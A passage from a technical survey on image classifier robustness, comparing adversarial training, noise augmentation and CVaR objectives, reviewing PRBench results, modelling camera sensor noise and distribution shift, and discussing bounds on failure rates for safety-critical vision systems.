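*RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly. Conformal calibration, done once on held-out images, then turns these predictions into radii that are valid with high probability. This guarantee normally applies to new images from the same distribution as the calibration images, so an attacker who can choose the starting image could look for one whose radius the second network overestimates. Sampling gives a separate confidence level for each image, regardless of who chose it.

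## Whether training against one threat protects against the other

Randomised smoothing changes how a system uses a network after training, but developers can also train the network on perturbed images. The perturbations can be random, or an attack can make them as harmful as possible. Networks trained against attacks usually also lose fewer correct answers to noise. But they make more mistakes on ordinary images, and in weak noise those mistakes can outweigh the benefit. Networks trained on random noise still fail almost completely against strong attacks.

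### Objectives between the average and the worst case

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average loss on a set of labelled images. Standard training uses only clean images. Other objectives include perturbations and differ in how they combine the losses from many perturbations of one image. Let ℓ(δ) be the loss on an image after perturbation δ. Suppose the network fails badly on 1% of the perturbation set, where the loss is 10, and has a loss of 0.1 on the rest.

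Noise augmentation adds a random perturbation to each training image, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\,\ell(\delta).$$

The average over perturbations is about 0.2 in the example. If the failures covered only a billionth of the set, the average would be 0.1, the same as with no failures. Very rare failures therefore have almost no effect on this objective.

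Adversarial training minimises the largest loss instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(\delta).$$

The maximum is 10 whether the failures cover 1% of the set or a billionth of it, so this objective does not depend on how common they are. In practice, developers approximate the maximum with an attack such as PGD, and training then does not account for any failure that the attack misses.

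Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue that most people want something between these extremes. They propose a family of objectives with a parameter *q*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\,\ell(\delta)^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With *q* = 1, this is noise augmentation. As *q* grows, the highest losses dominate, and for a smooth loss the expression approaches the maximum loss. A moderate *q* gives weight to small regions where the network fails, but little to regions with almost no probability.

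Robey and colleagues object that nobody can tell from *q* what share of perturbations the network will withstand. They set a tolerance *p* and minimise the smallest loss level that at most a share *p* of the perturbations exceed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\min\big\{u:\;\Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}\big(\ell(\delta)>u\big)\le p\big\}.$$

This objective ignores the worst share *p* of the perturbations completely. Investors use the same quantity, called value-at-risk, to describe how much a portfolio could lose. It is hard to optimise, so Robey and colleagues replace it with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share *p*:

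$$\min_{\alpha}\Big(\alpha+\frac1p\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\max\big(0,\,\ell(\delta)-\alpha\big)\Big).$$

The algorithm draws random perturbations of each image, adjusts a threshold α until about a share *p* of the draws have a loss above it, and updates the network using only those draws. Conditional value-at-risk is never lower than value-at-risk, so the algorithm also penalises failures that the original objective would not.

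The objectives give very different values for the example network:

| Objective for one image | Failures cover 1% of the set | Failures cover a billionth |
|---|---|---|
| Average over noise (*q* = 1) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| *q* = 10 | 6.31 | 1.26 |
| *q* = 100 | 9.55 | 8.13 |
| Value-at-risk, *p* = 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CVaR, *p* = 5% | 2.08 | 0.10 |
| Worst case | 10 | 10 |

These are exact values, but training has to estimate them from samples. With 20 random draws per image, the usual number for CVaR training, failures that cover 1% of the set appear in the sample 18% of the time, and failures that cover a billionth of it practically never appear.

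Random sampling also works poorly for large *q*, because the rare high losses that dominate the result are usually missing from the sample. Rice and colleagues therefore use path sampling. They draw perturbations with a probability proportional to μ(δ)ℓ(δ)<sup>*t*</sup> and raise *t* in small steps from 0 to *q*. The first draws are ordinary noise, and later ones concentrate where the loss is high. A Markov chain that follows the gradient of the loss produces the draws. If μ<sub>*t*</sub> is the distribution at step *t*, then

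$$\log\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\,\ell(\delta)^q\Big)^{1/q}=\frac1q\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu_t}\log\ell(\delta)\,dt,$$

so the geometric mean of the sampled losses estimates the objective. For a standard CIFAR-10 network and *q* = 1,000, path sampling gave 4.99, while random sampling gave only 1.22.

Rice and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks under changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. Lower losses are better:

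| Training | *q* = 1 | *q* = 10 | *q* = 100 | *q* = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The network trained on noise does best for *q* up to 10, and the adversarially trained network from *q* = 100 upwards. The adversarially trained network's loss hardly changes with *q*, but it is higher at low *q* because the network is less accurate on ordinary images.

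Rice and colleagues also used their objective for training. On MNIST, training with *q* = 1,000 and path sampling reduced the loss under attack to 1.65, between the 7.36 for noise augmentation and the 0.27 for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the sampling required too much computation for training to work well.

### Whether tolerating rare failures saves accuracy and data

Robey and colleagues argue that a network allowed to fail on a small share of perturbations can be more accurate than one that must withstand all of them, and can learn from fewer examples. Robey repeats both arguments in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024).

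The argument about accuracy uses two classes of data, each a spherical Gaussian in *d* dimensions, and a classifier with a flat boundary between them. Perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε.

1. A worst-case adversary moves every point by ε straight towards the boundary. To withstand this, a point must be at least ε away from it.
2. With a tolerance *p*, the boundary may cut off a share *p* of the ball around the point. The point can therefore be closer, at a distance *v*<sub>*p*</sub>.
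3. As with Gaussian noise, a random perturbation in high dimensions moves the point very little towards the boundary. For *p* = 1%, *v*<sub>*p*</sub> is about 2.33 ε/√*d*. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, this is only 4% of ε.

Suppose the classes are equally common, their centres are two standard deviations from the boundary, and ε is one standard deviation. The classifier then mislabels 2.3% of clean inputs. About 2.5% of inputs have a violation rate above 1%, but 15.9% have at least one failure within the ball. As *d* grows, the share of inputs whose violation rate exceeds any fixed tolerance above zero approaches 2.3%, while the share with at least one failure stays at 15.9%.

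In this balanced example, however, the same classifier is the best possible one by all three measures, so training for the worst case would not reduce accuracy on clean data. It does reduce it when one class is more common. If one class is nine times as common as the other, the error rate on clean data is 1.2% for the best ordinary classifier, 1.9% for the best worst-case classifier, and about 1.2% for the best classifier with a tolerance of 1%.

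The result depends on keeping ε fixed as *d* grows, as does Sutton and colleagues' bound. If the noise per pixel stays fixed instead, tolerating some failures still helps, but the remaining penalty does not disappear in high dimensions.

For any chosen tolerance *p*<sub>0</sub>, Robey and colleagues construct a family of classifiers. Learning a worst-case robust classifier from this family requires a number of examples proportional to log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>), and this logarithm is about 30 for a tolerance of one in a billion. If the classifier only has to be robust with tolerance *p*<sub>0</sub>, a fixed number of examples is enough. The construction proves that such a reduction is possible, but not that it occurs for image classifiers.

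Experiments suggest that adversarial training needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD attacks, and its accuracy under attack was 25 percentage points higher on the training images than on new ones. For a large vision transformer, the difference was 52 points. But training on heavy noise causes a similar problem. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.15. It correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

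Robey and colleagues tested their CVaR method on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, about 0.03. Their scores include all test images, whether or not the network classified the clean version correctly:

| Training | Clean images | Uniform noise | PGD attack | Images with an estimated violation rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 91.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
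| CVaR | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |

At the setting Robey and colleagues chose for this comparison, CVaR training avoided nearly all of the loss of accuracy on clean images and gave the best results in noise, but it gave no protection against the attack. They report that lowering the tolerance improves accuracy under attack and reduces accuracy on clean images, so the method can be adjusted towards worst-case training.

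### What PRBench measured

Zhang and colleagues built PRBench because earlier studies of training for probabilistic robustness used different scores and included few adversarial methods. Its 229 networks cover 13 training methods, ten architectures and seven image datasets, from MNIST to a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Most were trained with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Zhang and colleagues tested the networks on 100 random perturbations of each test image at each of several noise levels. They also ran several attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

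They conclude that adversarial training generally also improves probabilistic robustness, whereas training on noise does not provide adversarial robustness. They cautiously suggest that separate methods for random noise may be largely unnecessary in practice.

Part of this conclusion follows because the worst-case claim implies the probabilistic one. But this implication covers only images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set, and even after adversarial training, it classifies fewer than half of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. Experiments are needed to show whether adversarial training helps with the other images or with noise outside the set.

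The benchmark's noise scores also answer a narrower question than a user might expect. They include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, whereas the AutoAttack scores include every test image. Multiplying a noise score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test cases in which the network is correct both before and after the noise. The last two columns below show this product for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a common medium-sized image network:

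| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise score at 0.03 | Noise score at 0.12 | Correct overall at 0.03 | Correct overall at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | not given | 99.41% | 85.32% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
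| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

In weak noise, the adversarially trained network has the highest noise score but the lowest overall accuracy. In a system that faces only such noise, it would be wrong more than twice as often as the standard network. When the noise is four times as strong, the adversarially trained network is correct in about 80% of cases and the standard one in about 45%.

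The overall figures leave out wrong answers that noise corrects, so the true accuracy could be higher. This is unlikely to change which network is more accurate in weak noise. At 0.03, the adversarially trained network would catch up with the standard one only if noise corrected more than half of its mistakes. Robey and colleagues counted every image in their experiment and found almost the same difference, 91.3% against 84.2%. At 0.12, corrections could add at most about five points to the standard network's 45%, so the adversarially trained network is clearly more accurate there.

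Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images on purpose. They argue that a network that repeats a wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense, and they criticise the code of Robey and colleagues for including such images. But Robey and colleagues use the true-label definition, which already counts a stable wrong answer as a failure. Excluding these images removes those failures from the score. One adversarially trained network in the benchmark misclassifies 26% of clean images but has a noise score of 99.27%, higher than the standard network's 97.64%. The noise score is useful for measuring how much harm noise adds, but it does not measure how often the network is right.

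The results for Gaussian noise augmentation are the strongest evidence that noise training is still needed. On uniform test noise, the network trained with Gaussian noise beats the adversarially trained one by nine points at 0.03 and matches it at 0.12, which is well outside the training range. When Zhang and colleagues tested with Gaussian noise instead, the adversarially trained network did better at the highest noise level, with about 77% correct overall compared with 66%. The better choice for a system without attackers therefore depends on the strength and distribution of the noise.

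The case for adversarial training in heavy noise is even weaker for larger networks. Zhang and colleagues also trained five pretrained vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For the largest, with 307 million parameters, the same calculation at 0.12 gives 86.7% correct overall after standard training, 89.1% after training on uniform noise and 85.6% after adversarial training. These differences are small enough that wrong answers corrected by noise could change the order. But adversarial training no longer has the 35-point advantage it had with ResNet-18, mainly because the large network is already accurate in noise after standard training.

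CVaR training did worse in this benchmark than in the experiment of Robey and colleagues. It was less accurate than simple noise augmentation at both noise levels. It was also slower. Zhang and colleagues measured 61 seconds per pass through the training data for CVaR, 30 for PGD adversarial training and 3 for noise augmentation, although Robey and colleagues describe their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training.

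A weak attack also missed many of the CVaR network's failures. The network's accuracy was 41.8% under a PGD attack with ten steps, not far below the adversarially trained network's 50.9%. It fell to 33.5% with 20 steps and to zero under AutoAttack.

Ford and colleagues suggest testing new defences in Gaussian noise as a quick check. They examined several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had improved accuracy in noise. Such a test can raise doubts about a defence, but the networks trained on uniform noise and with CVaR would pass it despite failing completely under AutoAttack.

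### Methods that combine both aims

Zhang and colleagues developed AT-PR, which uses attacks to make failures rarer. It runs PGD from several starting points and selects the failure surrounded by the largest region in which every input fails. The network then trains on that example. Removing a large region should lower the violation rate more than removing an isolated failure.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 86.4% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 44.0%. Its accuracy is 86.1% at a noise level of 0.03 and 82.4% at 0.12. It is more accurate than a network trained with ordinary PGD at both noise levels, but scores about two points lower under attack. Each pass through the data also takes 160 seconds, more than five times as long as with PGD training.

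A simpler change to adversarial training worked about as well. Ordinary PGD training looks for perturbations that increase the loss on the true label. KL-PGD looks for perturbations that change the network's own output as much as possible, then trains the network to give the true label on them. Zhang and colleagues included this method to test which part of adversarial training matters most. KL-PGD had a clean accuracy of 87.6% and an AutoAttack score of 44.8%, and it was correct overall 87.2% and 82.9% of the time at the two noise levels. Each pass took only 27 seconds.

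Both methods reduce, but do not remove, the conflict between the two aims. In weak noise, KL-PGD is about five points less accurate than standard training. Zhang and colleagues also combine several measures into one score, and adversarial methods rank first when all measures have equal weight. That ranking includes accuracy under attack, so it is a poor guide to which method suits a system that faces no attacker. The researchers acknowledge that different applications would need different weights.

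### Fog, contrast and compression

Sensor noise is only one of the chance disturbances that a camera meets. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on the benchmark of common corruptions, which includes blur, weather and changes in lighting. The figures below are averages over five levels of severity, except in the last two rows:

| Change to the image | Standard training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise training (σ = 0.1) |
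|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Most severe fog | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Most severe contrast change | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Both training methods improve the benchmark average, mainly because they help with noise and some kinds of blur. In fog and at low contrast, both do much worse than standard training. With the most severe contrast change, the network trained on noise is right only about twice as often as random guessing among the ten classes. A carmaker that chose a network by its benchmark average could therefore get one that is considerably worse in fog.

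Ford and colleagues do not establish why this happens. One plausible reason is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, and both training methods teach a network to ignore small differences. Fog and low contrast do not resemble independent noise in each pixel, and when severe they can change pixels by far more than 8/255.

On MNIST, adversarial training can improve accuracy in one kind of noise and reduce it in another. In the experiments of Robey and colleagues, a PGD-trained digit classifier labelled 99.1% of images correctly in uniform noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, slightly more than a standard network. This noise stays within the perturbation set used in training. The adversarially trained MNIST network that Ford and colleagues tested did poorly in Gaussian noise and even worse in pepper noise, which turns random pixels black. Its accuracy in pepper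 noise was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for a standard network.

Noise training can be just as specific. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise, which raised its average accuracy on images with such noise from 40.3% to 67.5%. When they repeated the test with the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy images as compressed JPEGs, the noise-trained network reached only 40.3%, compared with 36.6% for the standard network. At the highest noise level, compression reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%, although a person can hardly see the difference compression makes.

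## Which distribution stands for sensor noise and benign shift

In the test by Ford and colleagues, JPEG compression reduced a noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10% without any attacker. The network labelled one noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards. Compression can also change which of two networks scores higher. At the three mildest levels of fog, an ImageNet network with standard training was more accurate than the noise-trained one on uncompressed images but less accurate on JPEG files.

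Every violation rate depends on its input distribution in this way. The estimators described earlier calculate the rate for a distribution that someone has to supply. Most published tests use uniform or Gaussian noise that is independent in each pixel. Wang and colleagues point out that these choices are only illustrations. Testers are supposed to justify a distribution for each application, which Wang and colleagues think is often infeasible.

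### How camera noise differs from independent Gaussian noise

Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, measured the noise of four camera sensors, two in an iPhone 11 Pro and two in Sony cameras. They took pairs of photographs of an evenly lit board and subtracted one from the other, which leaves only the noise. For a pixel with average brightness *m*, the variance of the noise follows a straight line:

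$$\text{variance}=a\,m+b.$$

The term *am* is shot noise, which arises because light arrives as separate photons at random times. The constant *b* is read noise from the electronics. If *a* is 0.0016 and *b* is 0.0001, a pixel of brightness 0.5 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier two-pixel example. At a brightness of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.039. At 0.1, it is 0.016, which is 16% of the pixel's brightness. A test that uses the same σ for every pixel therefore adds too much noise to some parts of an image and too little to others.

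Even careful calibration can give the wrong noise level. At high sensitivity settings, the iPhone's measured noise levelled off when it should have kept rising, and so did the noise profile that the manufacturer stores in each image file. But when Bhatt and Kaiser photographed textured scenes at the same settings, they found much more noise. They concluded that the phone smooths uniform areas even in its raw files, so the noise depends on what is in the picture. A tester who calibrated an input model on a blank board would add too little noise and could report too low a violation rate.

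The shape of the distribution also matters, especially for rare failures. *Fisher information flow in artificial neural networks* (2025) compares measured pixel noise with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, and reports that the two differ significantly and that no accurate model is readily available. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) reports that read noise has long tails, so extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian. If a network fails only when one particular pixel is at least six standard deviations too bright, Gaussian noise causes a failure in about one in a billion images. Noise with the same variance but a long-tailed Student *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom causes one in about 3,500.

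### Noise that pixels share

Many cameras read out an image one row at a time. In the spacecraft camera described in *In-flight calibration of ESA Hera's HyperScout-H imager* (2026), the sensor digitises all pixels in a row against the same reference voltage. When this voltage fluctuates, the whole row becomes slightly brighter or darker, which produces faint bands. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) models such banding with one Gaussian draw per row, shared by every pixel in the row.

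If both pixels in the two-pixel example have independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.03, the classifier fails about once in 5,000 draws. If they share one draw, each pixel's noise has the same distribution as before, but the two errors never cancel. The standard deviation of their sum rises from 0.042 to 0.06, and the classifier fails about once in 160 draws.

Faint banding can have a large effect when a network combines many pixels. Suppose a flat boundary lies 4σ from the image, and the direction towards it changes all 32 pixels of one row equally. With independent noise, the failure rate is Φ(−4), or about 1 in 32,000. Now let a share ρ of each pixel's variance come from row noise. The variance of the noise towards the boundary becomes

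$$\sigma^2\,(1-\rho+32\rho).$$

For ρ = 10%, the standard deviation roughly doubles and the failure rate rises to about 1 in 41. But if the network depends only on differences between pixels in the same row, banding lowers the failure rate to about 1 in 80,000, because the shared part of the noise cancels. A test with independent noise would miss both effects.

Disturbances can also persist. A speck of dust on the lens affects every image in much the same way, and a slow drift in temperature affects thousands of images in a row. A car that compares each image with the previous ones can discard a single error caused by random noise, but it may accept an error that recurs in every image. A per-image failure rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

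The relevant distribution is that of the images the classifier receives, after the camera has calculated missing colours, adjusted the brightness and compressed the file. These steps can spread an error from one pixel to its neighbours. Testers therefore need either recordings from the complete system or a simulation of every step in the right order.

### When the clean images change

In a benign *distribution shift*, the clean images themselves change, not just the disturbance added to them, and nobody intends to cause failures. For example, a car company might test its network in summer and sell cars that people drive in winter, or start selling in a country with different road signs.

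Let *v*(*x*) be the violation rate around a clean image *x*. If *D* is the distribution of clean images in the test and *D*′ the one after the shift, the average violation rate changes from

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,v(x)\qquad\text{to}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\,v(x).$$

After a shift, the rate for a particular image remains correct if the noise around that image has not changed, but the average rate across images may no longer be correct.

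If the shift only changes how often known conditions occur, a developer who has measured the failure rate in each condition can use those rates to calculate the new average. Suppose a network fails on 0.1% of noisy images by day and 2% at night. If 10% of images are taken at night, the average failure rate is 0.29%. If half are, it is 1.05%. A developer who has recorded only the overall figure of 0.29% cannot make this calculation.

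A weaker assumption gives an upper limit. If no set of clean images becomes more than *c* times as common as before, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\,v(x)\;\le\;c\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,v(x).$$

A rate of one in a million can therefore rise to at most one in 100,000 if *c* is 10. But this bound does not cover conditions that never occurred in the test, for which no finite *c* is large enough. If 1% of the new images show such conditions, the failure rate could be about 1%, even if the network failed only once in a million tests.

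A shift often changes the noise too. Night scenes are darker, so shot noise is larger relative to the signal, and cameras often respond by raising their sensitivity. The 2% rate in the example therefore has to come from tests with night-time noise, not from adding daytime noise to pictures taken at night.

### A guarantee for a range of shifts

A *distributionally robust* bound limits how badly a network can perform over a class of distributions. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove such a bound for shifts that leave the true labels unchanged. They measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance between partners that can be achieved by pairing each old image with a new one that has the same label.

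Other common measures only compare how probable each image is under the two distributions. If every image becomes slightly brighter and none of the new images could have occurred before, these measures reach their maximum, however small the change in brightness. The limit of Blohm and colleagues depends on Λ, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. It would be useless here because Λ would be 1. The Wasserstein distance remains small because each new image is close to an old one.

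Like randomised smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues changes the classifier. The system randomly alters each input before classifying it, but it needs only one altered copy per image, not a majority vote over many. With Gaussian changes of standard deviation σ, the argument has three steps:

1. Pair the old and new images so that the average distance between partners is at most ε.
2. If two partners are a distance *d* apart, their randomly altered copies have overlapping distributions. The probability of a correct answer therefore differs by at most ψ(*d*) = 2Φ(*d*/2σ) − 1.
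3. The curve ψ rises ever more slowly, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance. The accuracy therefore changes by at most ψ(ε).

Accuracy falls by at most 4.0 percentage points if the average change is a tenth of σ, 19.7 points if it is half of σ, and 38.3 points if it equals σ.

Distance can be defined by the size of a transformation instead of by differences between pixel values. Kumar and colleagues also certify networks against changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. In their colour model, one unit of shift doubles the strength of a colour channel relative to the others, so a small shift can change pixel values greatly. The corresponding guarantee covers only colour shifts. A foggy or blurred image would count as infinitely far from the original unless a colour shift could produce the same image.

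The bound also covers attackers, because it applies to every shift of the given average size, including one that changes easy images less and difficult ones more. For benign shifts the bound is conservative, because the colour changes that weather causes are not selected to be the most harmful for each image.

The bound is better suited to accuracy than to very rare failures. It limits the increase in the failure rate to one in a million only if the average shift is at most about 0.0000025σ. The developer also needs evidence from outside the proof that the future shift will be no larger than ε.

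### Taking the lowest score over a class of distributions

Wang and colleagues propose a similar approach for noise around an image. Their measure, non-parametric probabilistic robustness, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Instead of choosing one input model, the tester chooses a class *P* of distributions on the perturbation set *S* and takes the lowest probability of a correct answer:

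$$N(x,y)=\inf_{\mu\in P}\;\Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Let *A* be the adversarial score for the image, which is 1 if no perturbation in *S* causes an error and 0 otherwise. Let *Q* be the probabilistic score under one particular distribution in *P*. The three scores always satisfy

$$A\le N\le Q.$$

1. *N* is the lowest score in the class and *Q* is one of the scores in the class, so *N* ≤ *Q*.
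2. If *A* is 0, then *A* ≤ *N* because no probability is negative.
3. If *A* is 1, every perturbation gives the right label. Every distribution on *S* then has a score of 1, so *N* is also 1.

The order stays the same when each score is averaged over many images. The earlier claim that *N* equals *A* if *P* contains every distribution on *S* also follows. When *A* is 0, some perturbation δ* causes an error. *P* includes the distribution that puts all its probability on δ*, which scores 0, so *N* is 0. When *A* is 1, *N* is 1 by the third step.

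The lowest score across distributions equals the adversarial score only if the distribution can differ from image to image. If all images must share one distribution, the worst choice adds the same fixed pattern to every image. The lowest score is then the accuracy under the most harmful fixed pattern, which is usually higher than the adversarial score.

Wang and colleagues estimate *N* with mixtures of Gaussians. A small network sets the average, spread and weight of each Gaussian, and the program then enlarges the sampled patterns to the size of the image and limits the change to each pixel. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the margin by which the true label outscores the others. Finally, the program draws new perturbations for test images and counts the correct answers.

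For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, the scores were:

| Perturbations | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% |
| Learned mixture | 76.29% |
| AutoAttack | 0% |

These scores count only the 87.72% of test images that the network classifies correctly without perturbations. The failure rate for these images is about 2.8% under uniform noise and 23.7% under the learned mixture. If real conditions resembled the learned mixture, a developer who assumed uniform noise could underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about eight.

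### Why the learned score is not a safe lower limit

Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative. It is lower than the score for uniform noise, but it may still be higher than the true minimum *N*, because the program searches only mixtures of a limited number of Gaussians and may not find the worst of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to these mixtures and prove that it causes little error if the mixtures can closely approximate the worst distribution in the class.

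The reported results show that the search can end well above the minimum score. The score was 73.25% when one learned distribution had to serve for all images, and 84.17% when the distribution could depend on the image. A distribution that may depend on the image may also ignore it, so the minimum in the second case is at most 73.25%, and the 84.17% estimate was at least 10.9 points too high. The score fell to 36.92% with another version of the method, in which the distribution depended on the true label and the program did not enlarge smaller patterns.

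If the class contains all distributions on the perturbation set, *N* is 0%, as AutoAttack has already shown. The figure of 76.29% therefore depends on the restrictions on the mixtures and the quality of the search, neither of which comes from camera measurements. Wang and colleagues write that their method learns the distribution from data, but these data are labelled images and the network's responses to them, not recordings of noise. In the version that scored 76.29%, the mixture depended on the true label and on features that a neural network extracted from the image. Camera noise can depend on the brightness of a scene, but it does not depend directly on the label.

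The learned mixture is thus closer to a restricted attacker than to a random-nature threat model. Searching for a harmful distribution is still reasonable if every distribution in the class could plausibly occur. The lowest score then shows how much the choice of distribution matters. That score can be too pessimistic if the class contains distributions that no sensor could produce, and too optimistic if it leaves out real disturbances.

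Wang and colleagues tested the same ResNet-18 with the mildest level of motion blur in a standard benchmark. It classified 73.65% of images correctly, fewer than with the learned mixture. Mild motion blur also gave a lower score than the learned mixture in 16 of their 21 networks, including all nine with adversarial training. This doesn't contradict the proof, because blur can change a pixel by more than 16/255 and so fall outside the perturbation set. But it does mean that the score with the learned mixture isn't the lowest a network could get under natural changes to its images.

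### Choosing the class

In the two-pixel example, the result depends on what the tester assumes. In the first four rows, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 in each pixel.

| Assumption about the noise | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian and independent | 0.02% |
| Gaussian, with one draw shared by both pixels | 0.62% |
| Gaussian in each pixel, with any dependence between them | At most 1.24% |
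| Mean of zero and no correlation, but any shape | At most 7.4% |
| Any distribution within the perturbation set | Up to 100% |

The classifier fails only if the two brightnesses together drop by at least 0.15, which requires at least one pixel to drop by at least 0.075. Each pixel has a 0.62% probability of doing so, so the probability that at least one does is at most the sum, 1.24%, no matter how the two pixels depend on each other.

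Some verifiers can compute guaranteed bounds for such classes. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) assumes only that the mean and covariance of the noise are known, as in the fourth row. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, allow uncertainty about the distribution of each input and the dependence between inputs. They divide each input's range into intervals, set lower and upper bounds on the probability of each interval, and use a pair of functions to limit how the inputs may depend on each other. Their method carries these bounds through the network layer by layer and returns lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output is safe.

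The result holds for every distribution within the stated limits, unlike the score from a learned mixture. But the basic step for adding inputs requires going through every combination of their intervals. Five inputs with ten intervals each have 100,000 combinations, and an image has thousands of inputs.

Measuring the noise in each pixel and allowing any dependence between pixels also has a problem that faster computers would not solve. For images, this assumption gives up most of the difference between noise and an attack, because the effects on different pixels no longer have to cancel out. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change together in the direction that harms the network most. Suppose the boundary is 4σ away and all the values matter equally. Independent Gaussian noise then causes a failure once in 32,000 draws. If all the values share a single draw, about 47% of draws cause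 a failure, and the most harmful dependence raises this to about 97%, without changing the noise in any single pixel.

Limiting how much more probable any image may become doesn't work well for pixel noise either. If uniform noise in 3,072 values becomes 10% weaker, the perturbations that are still possible become about 10<sup>140</sup> times as probable as before. A tenfold limit is useful for the mix of day and night scenes, but for pixel noise it would exclude even this slight change.

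A more defensible class of perturbations is based on physical causes. A fluctuating reference voltage makes the pixels in a row change together, and a moving camera blurs the image in one direction. Nothing in the camera makes the noise follow the direction in which the network is weakest. The tester can therefore vary measurable quantities, such as shot noise strength, the share of row noise, blur length and compression quality, within ranges that recordings support.

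The failure rate for a mixture of conditions is the average of their rates, so no mixture is worse than the worst single condition. To look for the worst case, the tester can test many combinations of settings and report the highest failure rate. If *n* draws from each combination produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that every tested combination has a failure rate of at most 3/*n*. The tester doesn't need to correct for the number of combinations, because a combination with a higher rate would have had to pass its own test by luck. The bound doesn't cover untested combinations or causes that nobody thought to include.

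### Causes that nobody included

Driscoll, an engineer at the aerospace company Honeywell, warns in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that engineers are bad at deciding what to include. He argues that people "fatally underestimate" how likely events are. Designers dismiss a failure as not credible even though it occurs far more often than their safety requirements allow.

His explanation is that safety-critical systems usually have to fail less than once in 10 million to one billion hours, while a typical designer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems, almost none of it in conditions of actual use. By the 3/*n* rule, 5,000 hours without a particular failure show only that its rate is below about 0.0006 per hour, which is 6,000 to 600,000 times the permitted rate.

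In one of Driscoll's examples, from May 2008, a Space Shuttle's four control computers began to disagree while the shuttle was being fueled, although none of them was faulty. A diode had cracked in a device that sent messages to all four. The crack made the diode behave like a capacitor, which left the signal at the start of each message so weak that only some of the computers could read the first bits. An engineer listing the ways a diode can fail might not have thought of it acting as a capacitor.

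In another case, three redundant units of a military system shared a strong metal enclosure. A capacitor in one exploded, and the fragments disabled the other two. If each unit fails independently with a probability of one in a thousand, all three fail with a probability of one in a billion. That calculation did not apply because one explosion could disable all three units, much as a calculation for independent pixels does not apply when pixels in a row share noise.

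These cases show that an expert's belief that something cannot happen is weak evidence for a rate of one in a billion. They don't show how often an input model omits an important cause, because Driscoll chose them for being extraordinary and none involves a neural network.

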